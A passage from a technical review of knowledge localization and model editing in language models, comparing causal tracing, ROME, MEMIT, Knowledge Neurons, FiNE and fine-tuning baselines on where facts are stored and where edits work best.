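| Layer 8 only | 59.7 | 21.0 | 80.5 |
| MEMIT | 94.3 | 48.0 | 77.5 |
| BLUE | 96.9 | 60.1 | 81.0 |
| Forward replay | 99.8 | 61.0 | 82.7 |

Forward replay does only slightly better than BLUE here, but both do much better than MEMIT on rewordings. Neither loses specificity, although BLUE did in the larger batches. Forward replay also raised AlphaEdit's result on rewordings from 44.4% to 59.1%.

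*Hierarchical Orthogonal Residual Spread for Precise Massive Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) also divides the change among layers, but sets the shares of neighbouring layers at right angles to each other so that the layers do not duplicate each other's contributions.

Forward replay departs from spreading an edit evenly across layers. Layer 4 alone closes 63% of the gap, and the later layers mostly correct the remainder. Liu and colleagues see this concentration in the early layers as the main limitation of their method, and they consider it an open question how to divide an edit well among several layers.

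## The view that the place of storage does not decide where to edit

The designers of ROME and MEMIT used causal tracing to decide where to edit. They reasoned from three claims: a model keeps a fact in a limited region, tracing finds that region, and an edit works best there. ROME's success in the middle layers seemed to support all three, but the first two can be true without the third. For instance, tracing might correctly find a fact in layers 16 to 20 while an edit at layer 6 works just as well.

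### Comparing traces and edits fact by fact

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work better at the layers where tracing locates the fact. They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, already completed correctly. For each fact, they traced the feed-forward layers, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. They then used ROME to write a false answer at each of nine layers, including the first, the last and ROME's default, layer 6.

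They scored each edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

rewrite score = (P(after) − P(before)) / (1 − P(before))

Here P is the probability of the new answer. If an edit raises "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.51, the score is 0.49 / 0.98 = 0.5. They put the trace on a similar scale, as the fraction of the lost probability that restoring the layers recovers:

tracing effect = (P(restored) − P(corrupted)) / (P(clean) − P(corrupted))

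This P is the probability of the old answer. For each layer they took the highest effect at any token.

Many facts had their strongest effect outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. At layer 6, the correlation between the strength of a fact's effect and how easily it could be overwritten there was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. If edits worked best where the model stores a fact, the correlation should be positive.

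Hase and colleagues also used regression to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores they could predict:

| Information in the regression | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once they knew the layer, the trace added only 0.1 percentage points.

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because nearly all of the explained variation seems to come from one layer. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, where we estimate from the reported errors that it was close to zero. Edits to the last layer fail because ROME writes its new value at the last subject token, and after that layer no attention remains to carry the value to the end of the prompt.

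Scores near 100% at the other layers also left little variation for tracing to predict. The results on reworded prompts are more informative because they varied more within each layer. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variation in these results, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 30.3%, so tracing was still a poor guide to where to edit.

The finding held on zsRE, in GPT-2 XL, with ten restored layers, and with effects measured only at the last subject token. It also held when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting feed-forward outputs to zero. The finding might still have arisen because most facts are spread so widely that every edit hits part of them. To check, they selected 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. The choice of layer explained 92.7% of the variation for these facts, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 92.9%.

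### Making the edit resemble the trace

Writing a new fact may not require knowing where the old one is, but erasing or strengthening the old one might. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing tasks. They used ROME, MEMIT and two versions of fine-tuning, one on a single layer and one on five adjacent layers. The last column gives the most that tracing added to the explained variation with any of these methods, in percentage points:

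| Task | Goal of the edit | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Give a new, false answer | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer that the model produces when noise hides the subject | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make the correct answer less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make the correct answer more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Give the correct answer even when noise hides the subject | 3.2 |

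Tracing helped most with fact forcing, where, as in the tracing experiment, the subject is noisy and the aim is to bring back the correct answer. Even there, it helped mainly with fine-tuning. It raised the explained variation from 63.4% to 66.6% with five-layer fine-tuning, but by only 0.3 points with ROME. An editor would still have done better to ignore the traces and always choose an early-to-middle layer.

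The erasure result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that a fact should be edited where the model stores it. One would expect that making "Seattle" less likely requires changing the weights that produce it.

### How an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere

The running sum may explain why an edit can work outside the layers where a fact is stored. Suppose layers 13 to 17 together add 3 points to the model's score for "Seattle" and 1 point to its score for "Paris". An edit at layer 6 that adds 4 points for "Paris" brings its total to 5, against 3 for "Seattle", so the model answers "Paris" even though the later layers still add more to "Seattle". ROME's search scores each trial vector by the model's final answer, so it tends to find vectors strong enough to outweigh whatever the later layers add.

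ROME's formula doesn't require the edited layer to contain the old fact either. It works whatever the layer currently returns, as long as the key identifies the subject.

Hase and colleagues hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this surprising because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, and they cite research showing that arbitrarily swapping a transformer's layers does great damage. When Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact, they cited earlier work for nearly the opposite conclusion.

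Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe a more detailed mechanism in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. In GPT-2 XL, a feed-forward layer's output matrix turns 6,400 neuron activations into 1,600 outputs, so at least 4,800 independent directions in the activations have no effect on the output. Some of these directions may still distinguish one subject from another.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and the output weights for the first two are 0. The Eiffel Tower produces the activations (1, 0, 0) and the Colosseum produces (0, 1, 0). The layer returns 0 for both, so it contributes nothing to the model's knowledge of where they are. If an editor changes the first weight from 0 to 5, the layer returns 5 for the Eiffel Tower and still returns 0 for the Colosseum. The edit changes the output for one landmark, even though the layer stored no fact about either.

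Makelov and colleagues found this kind of unused pathway in GPT-2 XL. They used gradient descent to find a single direction in a layer's activations, then copied the activation along that direction from one fact's prompt to another's. This could change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". Copying all of the layer's activations had a negligible effect, which suggests that the layer did not normally carry the difference between the two facts. Copying along the single direction stopped working when they removed the part of it that the output matrix ignores.

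They then showed that ROME's edits are approximately equivalent to similar one-direction changes across a wide range of middle layers. In a separate task about people's names, they found an effective direction even after replacing a layer's weights with random ones. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that never stored the fact. ROME could still sometimes change the stored fact, particularly in the layers where traces are strong.

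### What traces can still contribute

These results are consistent with ROME's sweep over layers, in which edits to the middle layers generalized best to reworded prompts. That sweep compared averages over many facts, while Hase and colleagues asked whether differences between individual facts matter for choosing a layer. If layer 18 were best for every fact, an average trace that peaks near layer 18 would lead to a good choice, but choosing a layer from each fact's own trace would only make the choice worse.

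Individual traces also seem unreliable. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with one prompt, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. Two wordings of the Space Needle fact led to layers 18 and 14. Such noise weakens any correlation, so the near-zero results may partly reflect poor measurements of where a fact is stored, but traces this noisy still don't help an editor choose a layer.

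Tracing may also measure where information passes through the model rather than where it is stored. Even when researchers restore only a feed-forward layer's output, that layer may be transforming information it received from earlier layers. Hase and colleagues favour this reading, but they still credit tracing with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average.

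More recent work suggests that the best layer depends mostly on the model. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited every layer with a variant of ROME and compared the best single layer for a whole dataset with the best layer for each fact. On CounterFact, editing the single layer in GPT-2 XL changed the answer with 98.7% accuracy, compared with 100% when they chose the best layer for each fact afterwards. The gap was larger on WikiBio, which has longer texts. The single layer reached 82.6% and the best layer for each fact 89.0%, while the layer chosen using average tracing reached 68.9%.

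Trying every layer is slow, so Datta and colleagues developed a faster method that also works back from the answer. For each fact in a small sample, they calculate how the layer's weights would have to change to make the old answer more likely, and how they would have to change to make the new one more likely. They multiply the two gradients together and add up the results:

score(L) = Σ g(old answer, L) · g(new answer, L)

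They then edit the layer with the highest score. In GPT-2 XL, this gave better overall results than choosing the layer by tracing in 11 of 12 combinations of editing method and dataset, but the average improvement across datasets was only 1.94%. Tracing did better than choosing layers at random.

The choice of layers can make little difference in other settings too. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of choosing layers in Gemma3. Edits to the last three layers succeeded 94.8% of the time, compared with 95.2% for layers chosen by tracing and 96.0% for layers chosen separately for each input.

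Researchers still use traces to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) traced each model separately and found that the peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced general rules in GPT-J. The effects of a rule's formulas and descriptions peaked in layers 2 to 4, and those of its concrete examples in layers 13 to 15. The method therefore edits the examples in a different group of layers from the formulas and descriptions. If such differences between kinds of knowledge are large enough, average traces could be useful even though traces of individual facts are not.

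### The same region in models trained differently

The diffusion models LLaDA and Dream learn from the text on both sides of a masked token, so ROME's choice of location might not suit them. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* tested this by comparing LLaDA with LLaMA-3 and Dream with Qwen2.5.

The researchers adapted MEMIT to masked text and edited 500 CounterFact facts in each batch. They tested edits at different token positions and in different layers, four layers at a time. In both diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, edits worked best at the last subject token. Many layers gave good results, but the early-to-middle ones were best. They chose layers 4 to 7 for LLaDA and Dream, 1 to 4 for LLaMA-3 and 7 to 10 for Qwen2.5.

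LLaDA is stronger evidence than Dream that editing at the last subject token in early-to-middle layers suits models trained in different ways. LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, whereas Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5 and may have inherited some of its structure. Three other diffusion models also responded best to edits in this region.

The match between tracing and editing was much less consistent. In LLaDA, ranking the layers by tracing effect gave almost the same order as ranking them by editing results (rank correlation 0.98). In Dream the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked well in later layers where the tracing effect had fallen. Poor tracing probably doesn't explain this, since two other methods of locating facts, one based on gradients and the other on switching off feed-forward layers, each had a rank correlation of 0.98 with tracing in Dream.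 Three methods can therefore give similar results for where a model recalls facts without predicting where edits will work.

DiffuGPT, a smaller diffusion model, showed a similar mismatch. The tracing effect was strongest at the first token of the subject, but edits succeeded more often at the last subject token (91%) than at the first (62%).

### Why the right location was not enough

Almost 98% of the new answers in CounterFact are a single token in LLaDA's vocabulary. When the researchers used longer answers, MEMIT began to fail in the diffusion models even though they edited the same location. The table gives the percentage of successful edits for 200 facts at each length:

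| Tokens in the new answer | LLaMA-3 | LLaDA | LLaDA, repaired | Qwen2.5 | Dream | Dream, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 92 | – | 100 | 97 | – |
| 2 | 95 | 60 | 87 | 99 | 88 | 99 |
| 3 | 92 | 33 | 76 | 97 | 47 | 90 |
| 4 | 89 | 27 | 73 | 95 | 34 | 80 |

The problem was in the search for the target vector. MEMIT searched for a vector that made LLaDA predict every token of the answer while all of them were masked. But LLaDA generates an answer one position at a time, basing each prediction on the text filled in so far, and the search never included these partly completed answers.

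To confirm this, the researchers took edits after which the model predicted the whole answer correctly from a fully masked start, then gave the model the first correct token. This made at least one of the remaining predictions wrong in 33% to 53% of cases, depending on the length of the answer. In one failed edit, the new answer was "trance", which LLaDA splits into "tr" and "ance", but the model wrote "dance".

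Their repair leaves the location and the weight update unchanged. Each step of the search reveals a random selection of the answer's tokens and looks for a vector that predicts the rest. With four-token answers, this raised LLaDA's success rate from 27% to 73% and its success on rewordings from 14% to 36%. The repair also used four times as many search steps in LLaDA, but the extra steps alone raised the success rate to only 39%. The same repair raised AlphaEdit's success rate from 34% to 91%.

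### Fine-tuning without tracing

If many layers can store a new fact, ordinary fine-tuning might work as well as a method built around tracing. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) made an early case for this. It trained the model to predict only the tokens of the new answer, not the prompt. With this and one other small change, fine-tuning matched or outperformed specialized editors when editing many facts at once.

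Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* that earlier comparisons used fine-tuning badly. The usual baselines trained on one fact until the model learned it, then moved on to the next without returning, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Updates based on a single example were also erratic. One common baseline, FT-L, trained on only the last token of each answer, and most baselines edited the layers chosen for ROME through tracing.

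Yang and colleagues returned to the standard procedure, which goes through all the facts repeatedly. With 1,000 zsRE facts in LLaMA-3-8B, this change alone raised the success rate of the FT-M baseline from 75.3% to 99.7%, and from 67.2% to 91.8% on rewordings. FT-L still failed completely. Under the old procedure, only 51% of the edits in the first fifth of the facts still worked at the end, compared with 96% in the last fifth. Training on several facts at a time then reduced the damage to the model's general abilities.

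To choose what to train, Yang and colleagues tried 160 locations in LLaMA-3-8B: five choices of weights in each of its 32 layers. They ran the same kind of search in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models learned almost all the new answers at nearly every location. Edits in early layers, roughly 3 to 8, worked best on reworded prompts, and this range is close to the one MEMIT uses. Edits in later layers preserved general abilities better, especially when only one feed-forward matrix changed. Yang and colleagues gave priority to general abilities and chose the output matrix of layer 22 in LLaMA-3, all of layer 23 in Mistral, and the output matrix of layer 6 in Qwen2.5.

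Hase and colleagues found a similar conflict. In their experiments, editing later layers changed the model's general description of the subject less, but editing earlier layers gave better results on most other measures. The best place to edit therefore depends partly on which kind of damage an editor most wants to avoid.

Yang and colleagues call their method LocFT-BF. They compared it with MEMIT and two later methods from the same family, RECT and AlphaEdit, but not with ROME itself. These are the results for LLaMA-3-8B after 3,000 edits, in percent. The last column is the average score on five general tests after the CounterFact edits, where the unedited model scored 57.3:

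| Method | zsRE edits | zsRE rewordings | CounterFact edits | CounterFact rewordings | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 71.9 | 48.5 | 19.3 |
| RECT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 14.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 94.3 | 39.9 | 54.1 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 99.7 | 33.2 | 57.1 |
| LocFT-BF with random prefixes | – | – | 99.6 | 50.9 | 57.0 |

CounterFact's reworded prompts begin with unrelated text, and LocFT-BF did poorly on them until Yang and colleagues added random prefixes to its training prompts. MEMIT and AlphaEdit already use random prefixes. The change raised LocFT-BF's result in Qwen2.5 from 11.8% to 44.9%, slightly above MEMIT's 40.9%.

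The comparison does not isolate the effect of location. LocFT-BF trains on all 3,000 facts many times, whereas the other methods write facts in successive updates and can damage earlier edits. LocFT-BF can add a later fact by training again on the enlarged collection, which is practical as long as the old edits are still available. Yang and colleagues tested general abilities but not neighbouring facts. Damage to neighbouring facts was the main weakness of fine-tuning in the original MEMIT experiments, so it is unclear how much of that problem remains.

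The diffusion study found a different weakness in fine-tuning, which often failed on reworded prompts. With 500 CounterFact facts edited in LLaDA, fine-tuning with limits on the weight changes succeeded on 99% of the edited prompts but only 28% of the rewordings, while MEMIT succeeded on 91% and 56%. Scores on neighbouring facts were similar, at 22% for fine-tuning and 19% for MEMIT, compared with 18% before editing. Random prefixes might narrow the gap on rewordings here too.

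Fine-tuning without tracing still requires a choice of location. When Yang and colleagues trained all of LLaMA-3's weights on the zsRE facts, success on rewordings rose to 87.6%, but the average on the general tests fell to 40.4%. They chose their preferred layers by trial and error. For larger Qwen2.5 models, they used either the same layer number or a layer at the same relative depth, and both worked. They then trained the 72-billion-parameter version on 100,000 zsRE facts. It learned 99.8% of the new answers and gave them for 57.6% of the rewordings, while its average on the general tests fell from 64.8% to 62.5%.

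## Does a high score for the correct answer show where a fact is stored?

The attribution score in Knowledge Neurons measures how much of the answer's probability depends on one neuron. A high score does not by itself show that the neuron stores the fact. A neuron could raise the probability of "Dublin" because its value slot links Ireland to Dublin, because it favours the names of capitals in general, or because it lowers the probability of competing words, and the score could be high in all three cases.

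*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examines prompts whose correct answer is the capital of a US state, and a neuron that responds to the word "is" in phrases about state capitals. Changing the neuron's activation could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", for most of the prompts. The neuron strongly affects the answer "Austin", but it has the same effect for many other states, so it can't be where the model stores which city is the capital of Texas.

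Some neurons affect answers even more indirectly, influencing those about many facts without having to store any of the facts themselves. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studied what happens when a prompt contradicts something the model has learned. Removing "entropy neurons" from Phi-1.5 changed whether it answered from the prompt or from memory, and the effect ranked in the top 1% when compared with removing random groups of neurons of the same size. The model mostly shifted towards answering from the prompt.

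Knowledge Neurons compares different wordings of the same fact, which solves only part of this problem. All the wordings about Ireland's capital ask for a capital, so a neuron that promotes capitals in general would pass this filter as easily as one that holds the fact. The small overlap between the neurons for different facts is better evidence that Dai and colleagues found neurons specific to individual facts.

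In 2021, some early readers were sceptical for other reasons. They pointed out that the answer kept most of its probability without the chosen neurons, and that those neurons might also have other functions. They also doubted that a network would reserve individual neurons for individual facts, since spreading each fact over many neurons uses its capacity much better. Another complaint was that the paper showed only three hand-picked edits, which a later version addressed by reporting success rates.

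### The same method finds neurons for grammar

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the scoring method from Knowledge Neurons to look for grammar in BERT's neurons. Their test sentences came from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". BERT had to fill in the determiner ("those" or "that" in this example). For each of 283 determiner-noun combinations, they made 1,000 prompts and kept the neurons that the method identified repeatedly across them.

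Two neurons stood out. One appeared for every combination with "these" or "those" and never for "this" or "that". The other appeared for most of the singular combinations and none of the plural ones. However, Niu and colleagues did some of the selection by hand. They left out another neuron that appeared for about 90% of the singular combinations because it also appeared for 3% of those with "these", and so did not separate singular from plural cleanly.

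Setting the plural neuron to zero made every plural word tested less likely, including "two", "both" and "several", which were not used in the search. It also made "scattered" less likely. That word is not grammatically plural (one can write "scattered rioting"), but it usually comes before plural nouns. The neuron therefore seems to track which words tend to occur together, which only roughly matches the grammatical rule.

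The change had little effect on BERT's choices. BERT preferred the correct determiner in every pair of the main test before the change and in 94.8% of pairs afterwards. In three related tests, accuracy fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points. Niu and colleagues conclude that these neurons contain a high concentration of information, but that the rest of the model produces the final choice.

By other measures, the neurons for grammar and those for facts looked similar. Both were mostly in BERT's top layers. Niu and colleagues also measured how similar all neurons' scores were across prompts, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical patterns). Similarity was 0.55 to 0.67 for agreement between determiners and nouns, and ranged from 0.21 to 0.87 across factual relations.

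Their appendix also shows that the number of neurons per fact depends heavily on the threshold, which is the share of wordings for which a neuron must appear. In LLaMA-2, facts about the language of a work had an average of only 0.04 neurons each at the starting threshold of 70%, so almost none of these facts had any. They had to lower the threshold to about 36% to reach the target of two to five neurons per fact.

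They also questioned the evidence for ROME. In GPT-2 XL, causal traces for facts showed the familiar pattern of feed-forward effects followed by attention effects, but traces for grammar did not. For subject-verb agreement, the feed-forward effect was strongest in layers 30 to 35, after attention peaked at around layer 25. In one test, they used ROME to make the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

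Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", which people can often interpret but which are not knowledge. This conclusion depends partly on their definition of knowledge. They expect a model that knows a fact to apply it across synonyms and in both directions, but a one-way association between two words is still stored information. The grammar results count more against the scoring method than against the idea that facts are stored, because they show that a small set of neurons can score highly for grammar as well as for facts.

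### Different wordings lead to different neurons

If a few neurons hold a fact, the method should find the same ones however the question is worded. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this on facts from ParaRel. They found neurons separately for each wording and calculated a consistency score:

consistency = neurons found for more than one wording / all neurons found for any wording

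Suppose one wording leads to neurons A and B, a second to A and C, and a third to D and E. Of the five different neurons, only A appears more than once, so the score is 1/5 = 0.2.

They called facts with low scores inconsistent and repeated the test with three versions of the scoring method. All three versions classified 42% of the facts as inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA-2-7B and 77% in LLaMA-3-8B. These shares depend on the cutoff, and setting it another way changed them to 53%, 70% and 70%. The scores themselves are more informative. With the original scoring method in LLaMA-3, even the "consistent" facts averaged just 0.16, so about five in six of their neurons appeared for only one wording. Inconsistent facts averaged 0.03.

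Chen and colleagues then erased facts by setting the chosen neurons' value slots to zero. The table gives their results for LLaMA-3-8B. The three middle columns measure whether the erasure worked on the original question, whether it also worked on other wordings, and whether unrelated answers stayed the same. Higher scores are better in all three.

| Facts and neurons erased | Original question | Other wordings | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
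|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, neurons from one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent, neurons from one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent, neurons from all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Inconsistent, neurons chosen for consistency | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons from one wording had almost no effect on the others. When the neurons from every wording were erased, the effect carried across wordings, but the model's perplexity doubled, so some of this effect may reflect damage to the model.

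Chen and colleagues' explanation, which they call query localization, is that neurons are tied to a question rather than to a fact, and that attention selects the neurons for each question. To test the role of attention, they reduced attention to the token positions that received the most. This lowered the activations of the neurons for that question and the probability of the answer, while other neurons changed little. Increasing the attention affected the answer much less. They take these results as evidence that attention selects knowledge but does not store it.

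The experiment shows that these neurons depend on attention, but that would be true under almost any explanation of what they do. Attention brings in information about the subject and the relation, and a neuron that responds to either will become less active without that information. The results could mean that the model stores several copies of a fact and uses different copies for different questions. They could also mean that the high-scoring neurons process the wording, while the fact is stored elsewhere or spread over many low-scoring neurons.

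The last row of the table shows their practical remedy. It scores each neuron by its average across wordings, minus a penalty for variation:

score = β₁ · mean − β₂ · standard deviation

Suppose one neuron scores 0.3 for each of three wordings, and another scores 0.9, 0 and 0. Both have a mean of 0.3, but the second has a standard deviation of about 0.42. If both weights are 1, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean leaves the first neuron at 0.3 and lowers the second to −0.12. This penalty is a gradual version of the filter in Knowledge Neurons. The single-wording rows leave that filter out, so they are a better test of the raw scores than of the complete method.

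### Neurons that recur across unrelated facts

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, raised a more direct challenge by scoring neurons in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model with 124 million parameters. For each of 20 factual prompts, Balogh took the 20 highest-scoring neurons in the last layer. Eight neurons each made the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts. If the top neurons stored individual facts, they should have differed between prompts about Paris, Jupiter and gold.

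Many of the neurons belonged to a group of 27 that Balogh had already identified as "routing" neurons, which seem to adjust predictions according to how predictable the text is. On average, 7.3 of each prompt's top 20 neurons came from this group, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Balogh acknowledges that routing neurons would be expected to exceed chance, because they have a large influence and the score selects influential neurons.

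Niu and colleagues' lists of the neurons most important for grammar in the same model offer some independent support. They include four of Balogh's eight recurring neurons, three for masculine pronouns such as "himself" and one for singular verbs. It would be odd for neurons that store the capital of France to also be among the most important for choosing "himself".

Balogh then set each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero, which raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 prompts, by as much as 24.3 points, hardly changed for two and fell by 2.1 points for one. According to Balogh, these neurons push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "in", so removing them raises the probability of a factual answer that attention has already supplied.

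This looks like the opposite of the drop that Dai and colleagues found, but the experiments differ in several ways:

| | Knowledge Neurons | *Darkness Visible* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT-base, which reads text on both sides of the blank | GPT-2 Small, which reads only earlier text |
| Layers searched | All 12 | The last one |
| Neurons set to zero | About 4 per fact | 20 per prompt |
| Comparison of rewordings | Yes | None described |
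| Prompts | Facts from 34 relations | 20 |
| Change in the answer's probability | 29.03% lower, relative to its original value | 8.0 percentage points higher |

The sign of the score may matter most. If a neuron has a positive score, setting only that neuron to zero should lower the answer's probability. Removing 20 such neurons together could conceivably raise it, but a simpler explanation for a rise is that the top 20 included neurons with large negative scores. A neuron that promotes "the" at the expense of "Paris" would have a large negative score. Knowledge Neurons would never select it, because its cutoff is a positive score.

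The missing comparison of rewordings is a less likely explanation, because comparing rewordings would not filter out a neuron that appears for nearly every prompt. The neurons in GPT-2's last layer seem to depend on neither the wording nor the fact.

Balogh's result is therefore good evidence that influential neurons in one layer of one small model do not store individual facts. It is weak evidence about the neurons in BERT, and Balogh leaves that question open. The paper also suggests that ROME changes routing decisions rather than stored facts, but the result is weak evidence for this because ROME edits a middle layer of GPT-2 XL. A model that recalls facts in its middle layers would already have most of the answer by the last layer.

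Another experiment fits this reading. For 160 factual prompts, Balogh checked which words the last feed-forward layer's output promoted on its own. The correct word was among the top ten for only 18 prompts, and for none of the 15 about capitals. Most of those 18 involved highly predictable phrases, such as "300,000 km per second".

Looking at what a neuron writes can help separate these cases. *ACE* (2025) removed 27 neurons from Qwen3-8B that had high importance scores but whose value slots did not favour the correct word. The model still answered 59.4% of the questions correctly. Removing 27 neurons that did favour the correct word had a much larger effect. But even a slot that favours "Paris" might only help the model output a word it has already retrieved.

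### What it means for a fact to be located somewhere

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "located", which can refer to three different properties of a group of neurons or weights:

- **Readable**: someone can recover the fact from the group's activations, for instance with a small classifier.
- **Influential**: changing the group's activations changes the model's answer.
- **Editable**: changing the group's weights gives the model a new answer without much damage to other facts.

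A group can have one of these properties without the others. A classifier may recover information that the model never uses. The neuron for state capitals is influential, but editing it would affect answers about many states. Hase and colleagues found that the layers with the strongest traces are often not the best ones to edit.

The attribution score and causal tracing are both evidence of influence only. Meng and colleagues compared the two kinds of measurement in the appendix to the ROME paper and found that integrated gradients were very sensitive to local features but did not reveal the large-scale pattern that tracing had shown. This is a reason to prefer tracing for studying how information moves through a model, but tracing still doesn't test where a fact is stored.

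Whether a fact seems to have a compact location also depends on the units a researcher chooses. A fact that involves thousands of neurons might lie along a single direction in their activation space, or correspond to a few features of a transcoder, so failing to find it in four neurons doesn't mean that it has no compact location.

Dai and colleagues define knowledge neurons as those that "express" a fact, and their experiments support a claim about expression. Defenders of Knowledge Neurons can therefore reply that the method never depended on storage, but this is only partly convincing because Dai and colleagues also hypothesize that feed-forward layers store the facts and present their results as a contribution to understanding storage.

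They can also argue that editing only requires control over the model's answer. If changing a few value slots makes the model answer "Paris" in all the right places and nowhere else, it hardly matters whether those slots held the old answer. FiNE's success with random neurons supports this. The edit still needs to be specific to one fact, but the way the editor calculates the change can make it specific.

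Controlling whether a model expresses a fact is not enough to delete it. Switching off the neurons that express a phone number for one prompt may leave the number available through another. DEPN had this problem when the wording changed, and so did Chen and colleagues when they erased inconsistent facts.

### An experiment to separate storage from control

Switching neurons off can't show whether they store a fact, because the answer may also become less likely if they only help express it. A better test would be to move the neurons to a model that has learned something different and see whether the fact moves with them.

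Balogh tried a simple version with five pairs of countries, copying the activations of the top 20 neurons from a prompt about one country's capital to a prompt about another's. This transferred none of the facts, and the probability of the first country's capital changed by less than 0.02 percentage points. Balogh treats the result as an illustration because the sample is small. The test also covers only the last layer.

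Moving weights between models would be a more decisive test. Researchers could continue training two copies of a model on the same text, except that the text would place an invented company's headquarters in Oslo for one copy and in Lima for the other. The researchers would then find the high-scoring neurons in the Oslo model and copy those neurons' weights, including their value slots, into the Lima model.

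If the neurons store the fact, the Lima model should start to answer "Oslo", even when the question is reworded. If they only help the model name cities or headquarters, their weights should be nearly the same in both copies, and moving them should change little. Moving the weights can therefore distinguish the two explanations, whereas setting the neurons to zero could lower the probability of the correct answer in both models under either explanation.

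The test would need controls. Transferring random groups of neurons of the same size would show how much of the fact moves by chance, and transferring increasingly large groups would show how widely training had spread it. If transferring four neurons failed, the fact could still be stored in 400. Facts a model learns late in training may also end up in different places from those it learns early, so it would be useful to check the result in small models trained from scratch with the same starting weights and the same order of text.

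In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) used a related comparison, but created the difference by changing one fact in Gemma-2-2B with MEMIT. They then looked for transcoder features whose role differed between the original and edited models, and tested these features by adjusting them in the original model for 24 edits. In one comparison, adjusting the selected features raised the new answer's score by 9.98 points, against 5.90 for an equally large group chosen by influence alone.

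The two groups suppressed the old answer about equally well, lowering its score by 42.4 and 41.3 points. With a stricter filter, the group chosen by influence lowered it more, by 35.3 points against 24.8. The comparison between models thus helped more with the new fact than with the old one, as one would expect if MEMIT adds a new route to the answer without changing where the old fact was stored.

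## How the three granularities compare on the same tests

Neuron methods, ROME and MEMIT differ in how they use the answer as well as in how many weights they change. The table compares the original neuron method and FiNE, its 2025 successor, with the two layer methods:

| | Knowledge Neurons | FiNE | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the old answer | Scores neurons | Scores neurons | Traces a sample of facts to choose a layer | Traces a sample of facts to choose a range of layers |
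| Use of the new answer | Supplies an embedding to add | Guides a search for new slot contents | Guides a search for a target vector | Guides a search for a target vector at the last critical layer |
| Choice of location | For each fact | For each fact | Once per model | Once per model |
| What changes | About 4 value slots | About 20 value slots | One output matrix | Five or six output matrices |
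| Facts per update | One | One | One | Up to thousands |
| Insertion | Fixed change with no target | Search stops when the new answer is likely enough | Exact | Approximate |

An "exact" edit is exact only for the chosen key, and a reworded prompt can produce a slightly different key. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025), which runs Knowledge Neurons, ROME, MEMIT and PMET in the same library, notes that Knowledge Neurons and ROME can write multiple facts only one at a time.

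### How much of the model each method changes

In BERT-base, Knowledge Neurons changes about four slots of 768 numbers each, or 3,072 weights. ROME changes an entire output matrix, which in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 × 6,400 = 10.24 million weights, about 0.7% of the model. MEMIT changes six output matrices in GPT-J, each with about 67 million weights, for a total of about 403 million, or nearly 7% of the model.

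These counts exaggerate the differences. ROME's update to GPT-2 XL is a column of 1,600 numbers multiplied by a row of 6,400, so 8,000 numbers fully specify it. The row is computed from the key and the statistics of ordinary text, so the search for the new answer involves only 1,600 numbers.

By this measure FiNE makes the larger edit. In LLaMA-2, ROME's search adjusts one vector of 4,096 numbers, while FiNE learns a separate vector of that length for every slot it edits, about 97,000 numbers in all. MEMIT's total of 403 million weights in GPT-J covers a whole batch. If the batch contains 10,000 facts, that is about 40,000 weights per fact, roughly half of the 79,000 that Pan and colleagues count for one FiNE edit in the same model.

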